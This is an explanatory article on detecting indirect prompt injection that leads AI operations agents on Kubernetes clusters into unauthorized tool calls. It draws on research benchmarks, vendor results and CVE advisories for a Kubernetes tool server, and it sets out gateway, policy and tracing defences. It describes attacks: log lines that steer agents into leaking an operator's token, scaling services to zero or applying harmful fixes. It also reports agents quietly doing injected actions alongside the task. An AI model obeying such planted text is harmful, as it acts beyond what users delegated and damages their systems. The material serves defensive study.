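# Detecting prompt injection that leads to unauthorized tool calls by AI agents in clusters

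## How text an agent reads can lead to a tool call nobody asked for

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, carries it out through a tool and reads the result. Operations teams have begun to use agents on clusters, which are groups of machines that run containers under common management, mostly with the open-source system Kubernetes. The agent reads logs and metrics, sorts alerts, works through tickets, and may restart or resize a service, so it needs credentials. It also reads a lot of text that strangers can write. For example, a web service may log whatever its visitors type, and a customer can put anything in a ticket. If that text contains an instruction, the model may follow it and use the agent's credentials to call a tool that nobody asked it to call. To detect this, a monitor has to link the text the agent read to the later tool call and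 data access, but clusters normally keep these in separate records.

### The agent loop

He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, a paper on one defence against such attacks, write the loop down compactly. At step t the model receives a context

Hₜ = (T, A₁ … Aₜ₋₁, O₁ … Oₜ₋₁)

where T is the user's task, the A's are the model's past actions and the O's are the observations, meaning the results that came back. The model, π, then draws its next action from that context: Aₜ ∼ π(· | Hₜ). It is a random draw, so the same context can give different actions on different runs. An action may hold some ordinary text and one or more tool calls, and a tool call is a pair, the name of a function and its arguments. The program around the model runs the calls, appends the results Oₜ to the context and begins step t+1. When the model answers without calling a tool, the loop stops until the user writes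 again.

The program has to add tool results to the model's context because the model has no other way to learn what happened. For example, an agent that fetches the last hundred lines of a log has to read them before it can decide whether to restart the service. But the context is one sequence of text that contains both the user's request and the log. The program can label the parts, but the model's next action depends on all of them together. Nothing in the loop forces the model to follow instructions only from the user's request and treat tool results purely as information. Training makes models more likely to do this, but He and colleagues note that they still cannot separate instructions from data perfectly.

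*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026), a security design for agents on Kubernetes, describes two features of agents that worsen the problem. The model picks the tool and its arguments at run time, so nobody can review the agent's behaviour in advance as they would review an ordinary controller's code. Agents also increasingly keep notes, summaries or a searchable store between sessions, so text an agent reads in one session can influence a tool call days later.

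### Indirect prompt injection

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker who cannot write to the agent directly places instructions in content the agent will read. In the notation above, the attacker alters an observation, Oₜ, and leaves T and π unchanged. The altered observation becomes part of the next context, and the same model chooses its next action based on that context. The attacker does this without breaking into the agent, so the credentials are valid and the program runs as its developers wrote it.

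Podala Narasimha lists ordinary text in a cluster that can carry an injected instruction: a log line from a workload the attacker controls, an annotation on a Kubernetes object, a field in an incident ticket, and a third-party tool server's descriptions of its tools. A tool server is a program that offers tools to agents and holds the access needed to run them. Models read the tool descriptions to decide when and how to call a tool, so an instruction hidden there can take effect before the agent has called anything on that server. One real Kubernetes tool server had flaws that let pod logs steer an agent.

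Injected text doesn't have to look like an order. An example from He et al. reads like office procedure, saying that after a new colleague joins, someone should collect the messages from every chat channel and send them to an outside address for an audit. It never tells the model to drop its earlier instructions, and it got past PromptArmor, a filter that uses a language model to find and remove injected text. Runbooks and tickets are full of legitimate sentences that sound like this, so such injections are hard to catch with a detector that relies only on wording.

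### Two meanings of "unauthorized"

Security engineers call a privileged program that someone tricks into misusing its authority a confused deputy. A person who can write a log line may have no right to touch anything else in the cluster, but an agent that follows instructions in that line acts with its own permissions. Podala Narasimha describes the Kubernetes version as an agent that acts with its own broad identity instead of the authority of the person who made the request. Limiting the agent to the requester's authority helps when the requester is a junior employee, but much less when the requester is an administrator, because the administrator is also allowed to make the injected call.

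In the context of prompt injection, an unauthorized tool call is one that the user's request does not cover, even if the agent's credentials permit it. "Unauthorized" can also describe a call that the access rules forbid. The cluster refuses such a call and can log the refusal, so a detector can start from the refusals.

Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, try to turn this into a correctness condition. They compare an agent to a compiler, which is correct when the program it produces behaves as the source code prescribes. Likewise, an agent should do what the user's words prescribe, and every action should trace back to an instruction from an authenticated user. They call this condition instruction integrity. The difficulty is that a request such as "find out why checkout is slow" lacks the defined meaning that source code has.

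Suppose an engineer asks an agent to save money overnight, and the agent scales a test service to zero copies. The next night the engineer asks only for a summary of errors, and a line in the log leads the agent to scale the same service to zero. The two calls can match exactly, with the same identity, function, arguments and success code. The requests differ, but the cluster's records do not contain them.

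A monitor cannot raise an alarm at every call that outside text influenced, because acting on what it reads is the agent's job. In an example from He and colleagues, a user tells the agent to read a web page and then email Alice if the page is in English and Bob if it is not. The page's content may legitimately determine which of them gets the email, but if it leads the agent to email Carol, that email goes beyond what the user delegated. A user who says "complete the to-do list in this file" has handed the choice of action to whoever can edit the file, and He and colleagues' defence does not attempt to cover that case. Qu and colleagues similarly treat actions as authorized when the user tells the agent to follow some outside text, such as a recipe, and the actions stay within the scope of that delegation. Many operations requests probably fall somewhere in between. For example, an engineer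 who asks an agent to fix whatever the alert describes has delegated some choice of action, but has hardly authorized every action the alert's text might call for.

### Added calls and changed arguments

Some attacks make the agent call a tool that the user's task does not need. In one example from He and colleagues, a request to summarise email ends in a money transfer. The paper calls attackers who do this control-flow-based. Those it calls data-flow-based keep the expected tools and change only the arguments. For example, an agent that should summarise and publish a document publishes the attacker's text instead.

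An added call is easier for a monitor to detect than changed arguments. If the task is to summarise errors, a list of the tools it needs would be enough to catch a call that deletes a workload. Changed arguments can appear in a call the user expected. In an example from Qu and colleagues, a user asks an agent to help with a bug in a program on the user's own machine and email its findings to a teammate. An injected line in one of the program's logs causes the agent to copy environment variables into the report from a configuration file, where developers often keep passwords and keys. The user expected the agent to read the log and send the email, and the email goes to the right person, so only its contents are wrong. To detect this, a monitor has to trace where the contents came from. Taint tracking makes this possible by marking sensitive data, and whatever touches it, so that its later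 movement can be followed. Qu and colleagues want these marks to persist across sessions because an agent's memory persists too.

The distinction is also harder to draw when an agent has one very general tool. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that work in a terminal, gives the model a single action, one shell command per turn. Reading a file, installing a package and uploading a private key are then the same function with different arguments, so a list of permitted tools doesn't help.

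Some manipulation doesn't cause a wrong tool call. For example, an injected remark that a certain alert is known to be harmless may lead an agent not to act on it. Qu and colleagues treat this as a separate failure of judgment, and a monitor that compares calls with requests will mostly miss it.

### How often current models follow injected text

The success rate of these attacks depends on the model, the attacker's effort and the program around the model, so a single percentage means little without the design of the test that produced it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September 1, uses a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that runs public contests in attacking AI models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the contest behind the benchmark, in which 464 participants made about 272,000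 attempts on 13 models from late 2025. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it.

Gray Swan chose 1,804 attacks from contests of this kind, all of which had worked across several models. They cover 37 scenarios in coding, tool use and the control of a graphical screen. The injected instructions aim at irreversible harm, such as leaking or destroying private data. Against Fable 5.1, a single attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 1.0%. The 15-attempt rate was 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% for most of the others. The successes against Fable 5.1 came mainly from graphical screens. Its 15-attempt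 rate was 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use, the setting closest to cluster operations.

Those numbers are low, but the test has limitations. Gray Swan ran it, but Anthropic published the results, which concern its own model. In 23% of the runs, a safety classifier switched the work to an older Claude model, with no visible effect on the success rate. A bigger limitation is that the attacks were fixed in advance. In the same document, Anthropic reports a coding test with Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan had trained on the 40 test scenarios against earlier Claude models. With 200 attempts per scenario and no extra safeguards, 9.26% of attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1, and at least one succeeded in 31 of the 40 scenarios. When Anthropic switched on probes that inspect tool results for injected text before the model acts, the figures fell to 2.05% and 18 scenarios. Claude Sonnet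 5, from a lower tier of the same family, did far better even without probes, at 0.3% and 7 scenarios, so a stronger model is not necessarily safer against prompt injection.

Anthropic points out that real attackers do not usually know the deployment they are attacking, and that repeated attempts raise the chance that someone notices. The first point also applies to clusters, but the second applies less well, because anyone who can send requests to a web service may be able to fill its log with thousands of lines, and few people read those lines.

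A second measurement, from October 2026, gives higher rates, partly because many of its 19 models are old. Nguyen and colleagues combined 40 terminal tasks, including debugging and system deployment, with 56 attack scenarios, and hid the injected text in file names, file contents, configuration files, terminal output and archives. Without defences, a language model acting as judge found the agent compromised in 19.6% of runs, averaged across models. Fixed checks for concrete traces, such as altered credentials, put the rate at 15.4%. The judge's lowest rate was 3.2%, for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but this is weak evidence of robustness because a cost cap cut that model's runs short.

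The judge found GPT-5 compromised in 26.3% of runs, yet the model completed the user's task in 94.3% of all attacked runs. It often treated the injected instruction as a prerequisite of the task and did both, so a user who checked only whether the task was done would not have noticed the attack. Nguyen and colleagues also replayed 456 successful combinations of task and attack in two production coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, with the model unchanged, and only 22.4% worked again. An operator therefore cannot judge a cluster agent's risk from a table of results by model.

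There is less evidence from outside the laboratory. Researchers have demonstrated injection against deployed products. He and colleagues cite a reported weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an email extract sensitive information without any click by the user, but it is unclear whether anyone used it to steal data. The ClawHavoc campaign, which Qu and colleagues describe, was a real attack that planted more than 1,000 malicious add-ons on ClawHub, a marketplace for users of the OpenClaw agent, to harvest credentials and cryptocurrency wallets. But the harmful behaviour was built into the add-ons, so it is more a case of malicious software than of injected text in a log or ticket. Neither these cases nor the contest shows how often such attacks happen in practice. Dziemian and colleagues present the contest results as an upper bound for attacks within a single turn, because contestants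 could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for.

### The parts of a cluster that matter here

Kubernetes runs programs in pods. A pod is one or more containers that share a network address, and it has a service account, the identity it uses to call the Kubernetes API. Requests to read or change the state of the cluster go to the API server, which checks them against role-based access control (RBAC) rules before acting. These rules specify which verbs, such as get or delete, an identity may use on which kinds of object and in which namespace (a named partition of the cluster). The rules are coarse, and as Podala Narasimha points out, they cannot allow scaling while forbidding scaling to zero, because RBAC does not check the content of the change.

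The API server can also write an audit log, a record of who requested which operation on which object. But agents often reach the API server through a tool server, usually over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for how agents discover and call tools. If the tool server uses its own service account, the audit log shows that account's name for every request made through the tool server, even when twenty engineers share it. Some operators put an agent gateway, a proxy that checks and records each tool call, between the agents and the tool servers.

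A lot of activity never goes through the API server. For example, a script that the agent writes and runs can open files and contact outside addresses through system calls, which are requests to the operating system kernel. Ordinary containers on one machine share that machine's kernel, so the kernel is a good place to monitor them. eBPF, a Linux feature for running small verified programs inside the kernel, lets tools such as Falco and Tetragon observe what processes do. Some eBPF-based tools can also stop certain operations. A sensor in the kernel can follow a process tree, meaning a process and every process it started, directly or indirectly.

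### Four steps and their records

An engineer might ask an agent why a payment service keeps restarting. The agent reads the service's log, which contains an injected line. It then fetches a Secret (the Kubernetes object that holds passwords and keys) and runs a command that sends the contents to an outside address. To explain this, a monitor has to connect the engineer's question, the log read, the Secret fetch and the outbound command.

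| Step | In the example | Record it normally leaves | What the record lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted text enters the context | The log comes back as a tool result | The agent's message history, if its developers keep one; possibly an audit entry for reading the log | The audit entry names the pod but does not hold the log text |
| The model issues a call | The model asks for the Secret, and later for the command | The message history; the gateway's log, if there is a gateway | A log of calls alone shows function and arguments without the text that preceded them |
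| The tool acts | The tool server fetches the Secret; a shell starts the command | Tool server log, audit log, process records | The user's request and what the model had read |
| Data is read or sent out | The Secret's contents reach the agent, then leave the cluster | Audit log for the read; system call and network records for the sending | The reason for the transfer, and usually its contents if the connection is encrypted |

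The chain takes two passes through the loop. First, a tool call returns the Secret, which is added to the context. The model then issues a second call that sends the Secret out. Either call might seem legitimate on its own, since agents sometimes have to read configuration and they also contact outside services.

No single record shows all four steps because different programs record them, each for its own purpose and with its own identifiers. The message history comes closest. It can contain the request, the injected line and the calls in order, but it shows only what the tool reported back about the result, so a script's side effects may not appear. It also comes from the agent's own process, which Podala Narasimha counts among the components a defender should not trust. The API server is trusted in that design, but its log starts only when a request reaches it. Kernel records cover the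 lowest-level activity, but they identify processes and files, not conversations.

Dziemian and colleagues observe that most agent interfaces show a history of tool calls, but that its length and complexity make it prohibitively hard for a person to check. Asking the agent for its reasons is no safer, because a compromised model can produce a plausible justification for the injected action, as He and colleagues warn.

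Matching the records by time works reasonably well when one agent does one task. It becomes guesswork when several agents share a tool server, or when a command starts a process that acts an hour later. Podala Narasimha proposes linking the request, the model call, the tool call, the API server's action and any human approval in one trace. Every component must then pass an identifier to the next, but a script written under an attacker's influence may drop it.

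## Pod logs that steer an agent: flaws in a Kubernetes tool server

mcp-server-kubernetes is an open-source tool server through which an agent can manage a Kubernetes cluster. Its tools read pod logs, inspect and delete objects, scale services and run commands inside pods. Many of them work by running kubectl, the standard Kubernetes command-line program, with the operator's own credentials. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Mcp-Server-Kubernetes package*, a page in that company's public database of software flaws, lists six advisories for it, two from 2025 and four from 2026. For three of them, the published descriptions include an attack that starts with a line in a pod's log.

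| Advisory | Published | Flaw | What an attacker could gain | Severity (0 to 10) | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-53355 | July 2025 | Command injection in several tools | Commands run with the tool server's privileges | 7.5, high | 2.5.0 |
| CVE-2025-66404 | December 2025 | Command injection in the tool that runs commands inside pods | Commands run inside a pod, with access to its data | 6.4, medium | 2.9.8 |
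| CVE-2026-47250 | June 2026 | Argument injection in a general-purpose kubectl tool | The operator's access token and all the permissions that go with it | 6.1, medium | 3.7.0 |

Each attack follows the same path. An engineer asks the agent for a pod's logs, and the agent calls the log-reading tool. One of the log lines contains an instruction, which the agent follows by calling a second tool on the same server. The log-reading tool works correctly, and the flaw is in the second tool.

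Reading pod logs is routine for an operations agent. In *SREGym* (2026), a benchmark in which agents repair faults in live clusters, read-only kubectl commands made up 60–72% of tool calls. Two commands, one that inspects cluster state and one that reads container logs, accounted for about 87% of those reads. The agents ran 19 to 28 read commands before they first tried to change anything. An attacker who can write to a failing pod's log therefore has a good chance of getting text to the agent sent to investigate it.

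### Command injection in 2025

Command injection happens when a program builds a shell command from text it has received without checking for characters that make the shell run additional commands. GitLab's *CVE-2025-53355* (2025) reports that several tools in mcp-server-kubernetes had this flaw, which could let an attacker run arbitrary commands with the privileges of the server process. The fuller advisory, which the security company Corgea reproduces in *MCP Server Kubernetes vulnerable to command injection in several tools*, mentions prompt injection through pod logs as a way to exploit the flaw.

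One of the affected tools changes the number of copies of a service. A monitor that checked only tool names would have detected just a routine scaling request, because the harmful command was in an argument. That command would also have run wherever the tool server was running, which may be outside the cluster.

GitLab's *CVE-2025-66404* (2025) describes a flaw in the tool that runs commands inside a pod. The tool accepted a command as either a list of parts or a single string, and it passed strings to a shell without checking them. The severity score is lower than in July partly because it is based on an attacker who already has high privileges. Corgea's copy of this advisory, *mcp-server-kubernetes has potential security issue in exec_in_pod tool*, lists possible consequences that include reading secrets and environment variables in the pod and installing a backdoor in it.

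This tool is meant to run commands, though, so an agent that follows an instruction in a log line can use it to run a harmful command in the proper format, without any shell trick. Better input checking blocks commands hidden behind an innocent one, but it cannot verify that the engineer wanted a given command.

It is unclear whether anyone has used these flaws in a real attack. MITRE's official record of the July flaw, *mcp-server-kubernetes vulnerable to command injection in several tools* (2025), includes an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, dated the day after publication. CISA listed a proof of concept, which is a step below active exploitation.

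### The operator's token

CVE-2026-47250 is the best documented of the three as a prompt injection attack. When kubectl contacts a cluster, it can authenticate with a bearer token, a string that works for whoever holds it. The tool server offered a general-purpose tool that passed the agent's options straight to kubectl, with no list of permitted ones. Those options could point kubectl at a different server, and kubectl would send the token there.

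GitLab's *CVE-2026-47250* (2026) describes an attacker with limited access, such as a developer who can deploy pods but isn't an administrator. The attacker makes an application write one structured line to its log. Later, an operator with broader permissions asks an agent to read the log. If the agent follows the instruction in that line, it calls the general-purpose tool in a way that makes kubectl send a request containing the operator's token to the attacker's address. The attacker can then use the token on the real API server to do anything the operator's service account permits.

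The advisory reports two tests. One showed the token leaving and needed no cluster. The other covered the whole chain, using real pod logs, a live cluster built with kind (a program that runs small Kubernetes clusters for testing) and Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, as the agent. The tests show that the attack can work, but they don't measure how often it succeeds. The nearest published figure comes from the terminal benchmark by Nguyen and colleagues, where the judge found Claude Haiku 4.5 compromised in 8.4% of attacked runs. This is only a rough guide, because the tasks were different and the advisory doesn't specify a version of Haiku. A rate of 8.4% would probably be enough for an attacker who can write as many log lines as they like.

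The cluster's audit log would not record the diverted request, which goes to the attacker's server instead of the API server. It would show the agent reading the pod's log and then nothing more until the attacker used the token, after which the entries would carry the operator's identity. The outgoing connection starts on the machine that runs the tool server, so if that is the operator's laptop, a sensor inside the cluster will not detect it either. The message history would be much more useful, because it would contain the injected line and then a tool call with an unfamiliar address in its arguments.

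A score of 6.1 looks low for a flaw that could give an attacker control of a cluster. The score is based on an attack that is hard to carry out and needs a user to do something. It also counts only the loss of confidential data, not harm to the integrity or availability of systems. It therefore covers the theft of the token but not what the thief can do with it, which for an administrator's token includes deleting most of what is in the cluster.

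A related flaw published a month later shows how much a severity score depends on the assumed route of attack. According to *CVE-2026-61459* (2026), an entry in the open vulnerability database OSV, the tools that get, describe and delete objects let an attacker bypass a check for dangerous options, which again exposes the token. *Critical Argument Injection Vulnerability Contained Within MCP Server Kubernetes* (2026), from California's cybersecurity centre (Cal-CSIC), reports a score of 9.8, compared with 6.1 for the pod-log flaw on the same version of the scale. But it describes an attacker who sends requests directly to an externally exposed tool server, without having to persuade an agent. An operator who patched in order of severity might have left the pod-log flaw until quite late.

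The later flaw affects every version before 3.9.0, including 3.7.0, which had fixed CVE-2026-47250. According to another advisory, OSV's *CVE-2026-46519* (2026), settings meant to limit agents to read-only or approved tools just removed the other tools from the list that agents see. Before version 3.6.0, the server still ran a hidden tool for any client that called it by name. A monitor should therefore still check for calls that the configuration forbids.

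### What a patch leaves in place

The pod-log attacks require both an agent that follows an instruction in a log and a tool that does more than it should. The patches fix only the tool. On a fully patched server, the same kind of log line could still lead an agent to use a tool that works as designed to delete a deployment or fetch a Secret, if the operator's credentials allow it.

Patching the software flaws makes the remaining attacks harder to detect. Attacks that exploit the flaws put unusual values in tool arguments, such as shell characters or an unknown server address, and a fixed rule can check for those. Such a rule cannot detect a call to delete a deployment that nobody asked for, because the call looks the same as a requested one.

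So it matters how readily operations agents obey instructions they find in logs. Several studies have measured this, mostly with older models. Anthropic reported low attack success rates for Claude Fable 5.1, which suggests that the strongest current models would do better, at least against attack texts written in advance.

### False explanations in logs and metrics

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, tested an attack by someone who has no access to the cluster and knows nothing about its internals. The attacker sends faulty requests to a public web application, which records parts of them in its logs or traces (records of a request's path through the services). The requests cause enough errors to set off an alert, which brings in the agent. The planted text gives a false cause for the errors and recommends a harmful fix.

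The researchers tested two agent designs, each with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, on three microservice applications. The three harmful fixes were adding an untrusted software source, reverting to a version with known vulnerabilities, and weakening a security setting. They ran each combination five times, for a total of 180 trials. The attack succeeded in 90% of trials overall, 96% with GPT-4o and 84% with GPT-4.1. A trial counted as a success if the agent arrived at the attacker's fix, whether or not the fix was carried out. Another language model decided whether the two fixes matched, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 decisions they checked by hand.

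They also tried ten standard prompt injection texts that openly try to override the agent's task, in the setting where their own attack had worked best, but none succeeded. The agent recognised the log entries as malicious in 53.6% of those runs and ignored them in most of the others. The false explanations worked because they gave an agent looking for the cause of an outage what appeared to be the cause. The agent often added real details from the system, such as the exact version of the web server, which would make the bad advice more convincing to a human reviewer.

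Comparing tool calls with the request would not help much here, because someone asked the agent to fix the errors and installing different software is a plausible fix. A monitor would have to detect that the idea for this repair came from text an outsider wrote.

*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) also found that plausible text misled models more often than crude text. The study gave three small open models (7 to 8 billion parameters) tickets, alerts, logs and chat messages from network operations, and recorded the first tool each model chose. Without defences, the models chose an unsafe action in 82.5% of 240 attack cases. The rate was 67.5% when the text told the model to ignore policy, and 97.5% when it claimed, for example, that a manager had already approved the change. Warning the models that such text was untrusted reduced the overall rate to 25.6%.

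A check against a separate approval record, which the attacker could not edit, stopped all 240 attacks. This was almost guaranteed, since none of the attacks had a matching record. But the check also allowed all 30 legitimate changes, whereas a blanket ban on configuration changes blocked them all.

### Commands in cloud logs

The most direct measurement of how often models obey text in logs is *LogJack* (Shah, 2026). Shah placed 32 attack texts and 10 harmless ones in Amazon cloud logs, error reports and build output, then asked each of eight models to investigate each text five times. The test program intercepted the models' commands instead of running them. When the models were allowed to fix problems, Llama 3.3 70B issued the planted command word for word in 86.2% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 53.8%, GPT-4o in 52.5%, Claude Opus 4.6 in 8.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none.

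Rates fell sharply when the agents were instructed to report findings without carrying out any fixes. Llama's fell to 30.0%, Gemini's fell to 1.9%, and no other model exceeded 0.6%. The instruction is an easy way to protect an agent that only has to diagnose problems, but it doesn't help one that has to repair them. Nothing enforces the instruction, so an operator who wants a read-only agent should give it read-only credentials.

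Llama issued a dangerous command in 44% of trials with harmless texts, apparently because it treated repair steps in old incident reports as instructions. Opus 4.6 did so in 18% of harmless trials and 15.6% of attacked ones. For these models, a risky command soon after a log read is therefore weak evidence of an attack. Recognising an attack also didn't guarantee safe behaviour, as Sonnet 4.6 flagged the injection in 115 of 160 trials but issued some dangerous command of its own in 31. Shah identified dangerous commands by matching unvalidated text patterns, so the exact counts are less reliable than the large differences between models.

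### Filtering the logs

Scanning logs for injected text before the agent reads them can miss most attacks. In Shah's test, Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield caught 1 of the 32 attack texts and Google's Model Armor caught none. Both detected the same texts once the surrounding log format was removed. Pasquini and colleagues found that their false explanations consistently got past Prompt Shield and two other detectors. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on security logs under 48 conditions and found that some attacks survived all four of the defences it tried. Summarising logs was the most vulnerable task in that study, which is a problem because engineers may well see only the summary.

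Pasquini and colleagues had more success with a method that doesn't depend on the meaning of the text. Before the agent is deployed, their program, AIOpsShield, sends a unique marker through every public input of the application and records where it turns up in the logs, metrics and traces. It then replaces any text that appears in those places with a neutral label, such as a numbered user name. When they repeated their attacks with AIOpsShield running, every attack failed, and the agents did their normal work about as well as before.

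The method depends on finding every place where outsiders' text can appear, and it assumes that the application itself is trustworthy. The attacker in CVE-2026-47250 can deploy a pod that writes any text to its own log, with no user input involved. AIOpsShield would have no basis for masking that text. In a cluster that many teams share, some of the people who write the software may be less trusted than the operator whose agent reads its logs, and cleaning up user input does not protect against them.

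## Tool gateways and cluster audit logs: a 2026 Kubernetes design

Podala Narasimha's October 2026 design assumes that some agent will eventually obey an instruction planted in a log, which patching a tool server does not prevent. It also assumes that once an injection succeeds, the attacker controls every tool the agent calls and every argument it passes. Better training or filtering may make successful injections rarer, but no protection in the design can depend on either.

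Podala Narasimha trusts the Kubernetes control plane, the kernel on each machine, the agent gateway, its policy engine and the identity provider. The model, the agent's process and everything in its context are untrusted, so a detector has to rely mainly on records from the trusted components.

To make those observations complete, the design gives the agent's pod no network route to the API server. The pod can contact only the cluster's DNS service, the gateway and the model. Every change the agent makes to the cluster has to pass through the gateway to a tool server, which holds the credentials. The gateway therefore handles both the log text an agent fetches and the calls it makes afterwards. An operator who runs the agent on a laptop with working kubectl access loses that complete view.

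### What the gateway checks

The gateway authenticates the agent by its workload identity and the user by a token. It can exchange the user's token for a narrower one that names both the user and the agent, and the tool server then permits only actions that both are allowed to take. For requests to the Kubernetes API, Podala Narasimha suggests impersonation, a feature in which the API server applies the user's permissions and records both identities in the audit log. The log would then identify each of twenty engineers who share a tool server, instead of listing them all under a single name.

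Next, the gateway queries a policy engine, a program that evaluates access rules, to determine whether to allow the call. The query contains the agent, user, tool, arguments and some session attributes. Podala Narasimha includes a short example policy for one such engine, Open Policy Agent. The table applies this policy to an agent that is allowed to work in two namespaces, `prod-payments` and `test`.

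| Call | Decision under the example policy |
|---|---|
| Read the checkout service's logs in `prod-payments` | Allow |
| Scale checkout to 0 copies | Refuse |
| Scale checkout to 1 copy | Allow after a person approves |
| Restart checkout | Allow after a person approves |
| Read logs in any other namespace | Refuse |
| Propose a change in an approved code repository | Allow |
| Scale a service in `test` to 2 copies | Refuse |

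The two calls that scale checkout differ only in a number. A list of permitted tools would either allow both or block both, so Podala Narasimha considers such a list necessary but insufficient.

The refusal in the last row looks like an oversight. Elsewhere, the design lets agents make changes automatically in development, and in staging if someone is notified. The example policy has no rule for disruptive calls outside production, so it refuses them by default. Podala Narasimha describes the examples as illustrative, and the apparent mistake errs on the side of caution.

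The policy engine does not receive the user's request, so the example policy blocks any call to scale a test service to zero, whether the call came from an injected log line or from an engineer legitimately trying to save money.

The gateway also stores a hash, a short fingerprint, of each tool's description at approval and blocks the tool server if the description later changes. This would catch an instruction added later, but one already present at approval would become part of the approved version. The gateway can also strip markup that attackers often use to hide instructions in tool results, limit the size of the results and label their source, but Podala Narasimha doesn't rely on these measures to stop an injection.

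### Argument checks in current gateways

The open-source gateway that Podala Narasimha names, agentgateway, can enforce rules about a tool call's arguments, but only if an operator puts them in the right place. According to its documentation page *MCP authorization*, rules made specifically for tools can use the tool's name and server but cannot read the arguments, while a more general policy attached to the network route can read them. Another page, *About MCP guardrails*, describes a processor that receives a call's full parameters and can reject the call before the gateway contacts the tool server. Envoy AI Gateway, another open-source product, accepts both tool names and arguments in its rules.

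Jausovec (2026), in *7 practical MCP policies with agentgateway*, notes that rules based on tool names cannot distinguish a deployment to staging from one to production. With no rules, agentgateway allows every call, and a policy with only deny rules allows any tool it doesn't list, including tools the server adds later. If an external checker is unavailable, the operator can have the gateway refuse calls or let them through unchecked, and Jausovec recommends refusing them.

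Checking arguments works only if the gateway and the tool server interpret the call in the same way. A blog post from the Agentic AI Foundation, which agentgateway has joined, discusses how their interpretations can differ, for example when the gateway translates between protocols or inspects the body of a request. The policy check needs to detect whether it has received the complete request, because otherwise it might approve a call based on a harmless-looking part when the remaining arguments are harmful.

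### The log line that asks for zero copies

Podala Narasimha gives the example of an attacker who controls a workload in `prod-payments` and uses a log line to tell any agent that reads it to free up capacity by scaling checkout to zero. If an agent with broad permissions obeys, customers can no longer pay.

In the proposed design, the agent that reads the log has only read-only tools. It passes a structured summary to a second agent, the planner, which receives the summary as quoted data. This separation follows CaMeL, a 2025 research system that prevents untrusted text from deciding which actions a program takes. Two language models give a weaker guarantee than CaMeL's interpreter, because the summary can repeat the attacker's reasoning and the planner can act on it.

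If the planner does ask for zero copies, the gateway's policy refuses the call and logs the decision. If the gateway is misconfigured, the call reaches the tool server, which sends a request to the API server. There an admission rule checks the content of the change before Kubernetes saves it. The example rule stops agents from deleting workloads, scaling them to zero, or changing anything in the system namespaces or the agents' namespace. Because the API server enforces the rule, it also applies to someone who steals the agent's token and bypasses the gateway.

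As published, however, the rule would probably miss this request. It covers only service accounts in the agents' namespace, and the request comes from the tool server's account in a different namespace. Podala Narasimha writes elsewhere that admission rules should match the tool servers' identities too, but an operator who copied the example would have one safeguard fewer than expected. Impersonation creates a similar gap, because the request then carries the engineer's name. The rule also accepts any object that has no field for the number of copies. Some software omits fields whose value is zero, so it would be wise to test the rule on a live cluster before relying on it.

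In the last stage, Podala Narasimha expects a cluster of refusals to trigger an alert. But if the planner tries once and then reports that it could not scale the service, the attack may produce only one refusal, recorded in a single line of the gateway's log.

The attacker could also ask for one copy instead of zero, which both the gateway policy and the admission rule allow. For a busy checkout service, that might be almost as damaging. A human approver then decides after seeing the requester, the agent's rationale, the exact arguments and a preview of the change. The rationale is the least reliable of these because it may repeat what the attacker wrote in the log. The approval is valid only for that tool with those arguments, and it expires.

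### One identifier from the request to the audit log

The records in a trace are called spans, and all the spans from one task share an identifier that each program passes to the next. In one of Podala Narasimha's examples, an alert about checkout starts a trace that also includes the reader's log queries, a proposed restart, an engineer's approval and the API server's action. An investigator who found an odd entry in the audit log could use the identifier to look up what the agent had read beforehand. This would show that a log line the agent read and the call in the audit log belonged to the same task, but it would not prove that the line caused the call.

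The first links in this chain are fairly well supported. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for traces, metrics and logs, carries the identifier in a format that many web services already use. A finalized standards document from the Model Context Protocol project specifies where to put the identifier in a tool request, and some implementations were already putting it there. Google Cloud's *Monitor traffic through Agent Gateway* describes traces across agents, the company's gateway and tool servers that operators can match to the gateway's logs.

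In a worked example from *Observability in Agentic Networking*, a proposal from the Kubernetes project Kube Agentic Networking, an agent tries to delete a customer's data for a user whose role doesn't allow it. The model call, the tool call, the gateway's refusal and the gateway's audit record share a trace identifier. The refusal also has a span that identifies the rule responsible, and here it records a default refusal because no rule permitted the call. The project proposed its own fields for whether a policy allowed or denied a call because OpenTelemetry did not define any.

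The trace breaks at the API server. According to the Kubernetes tracing documentation, the server ignores the trace identifier on incoming requests because it is often open to the public. *KEP-647*, the Kubernetes design document for this feature, makes an exception for two privileged groups, since accepting identifiers from everyone would let a caller overload the server with trace records. In either version, a tool server with an ordinary, limited account cannot extend its trace into the API server. The sample configuration also records only 1 in 10,000 requests, which may be enough to diagnose a slow server but would almost certainly miss a single injected call.

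The audit log has its own identifier, which could link a trace to the exact audit entry if the tool server saved it in its span. According to a comment in *audit_init.go*, part of the Kubernetes API server's source code, a caller can supply an audit ID with its request. Otherwise the server generates one, and in both cases it returns the ID with the response. But Kubernetes' *package audit* warns that some responses lack the ID. It is missing when the audit policy doesn't record the request. It can also be missing when the API server acts as a proxy, as it does for commands run inside pods, which are among the most dangerous actions an agent can take in a cluster.

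A complete chain of identifiers is of little use if the records lack detail. According to agentgateway's *MCP observability*, the gateway by default logs the tool's name, the server, the session and the trace identifier, but not the arguments or results. Scaling checkout to zero and scaling it to ten would produce the same kind of entry. Operators can add the arguments and results, and the log would then contain the injected line and the later call under one session identifier, which is most of what an investigator needs.

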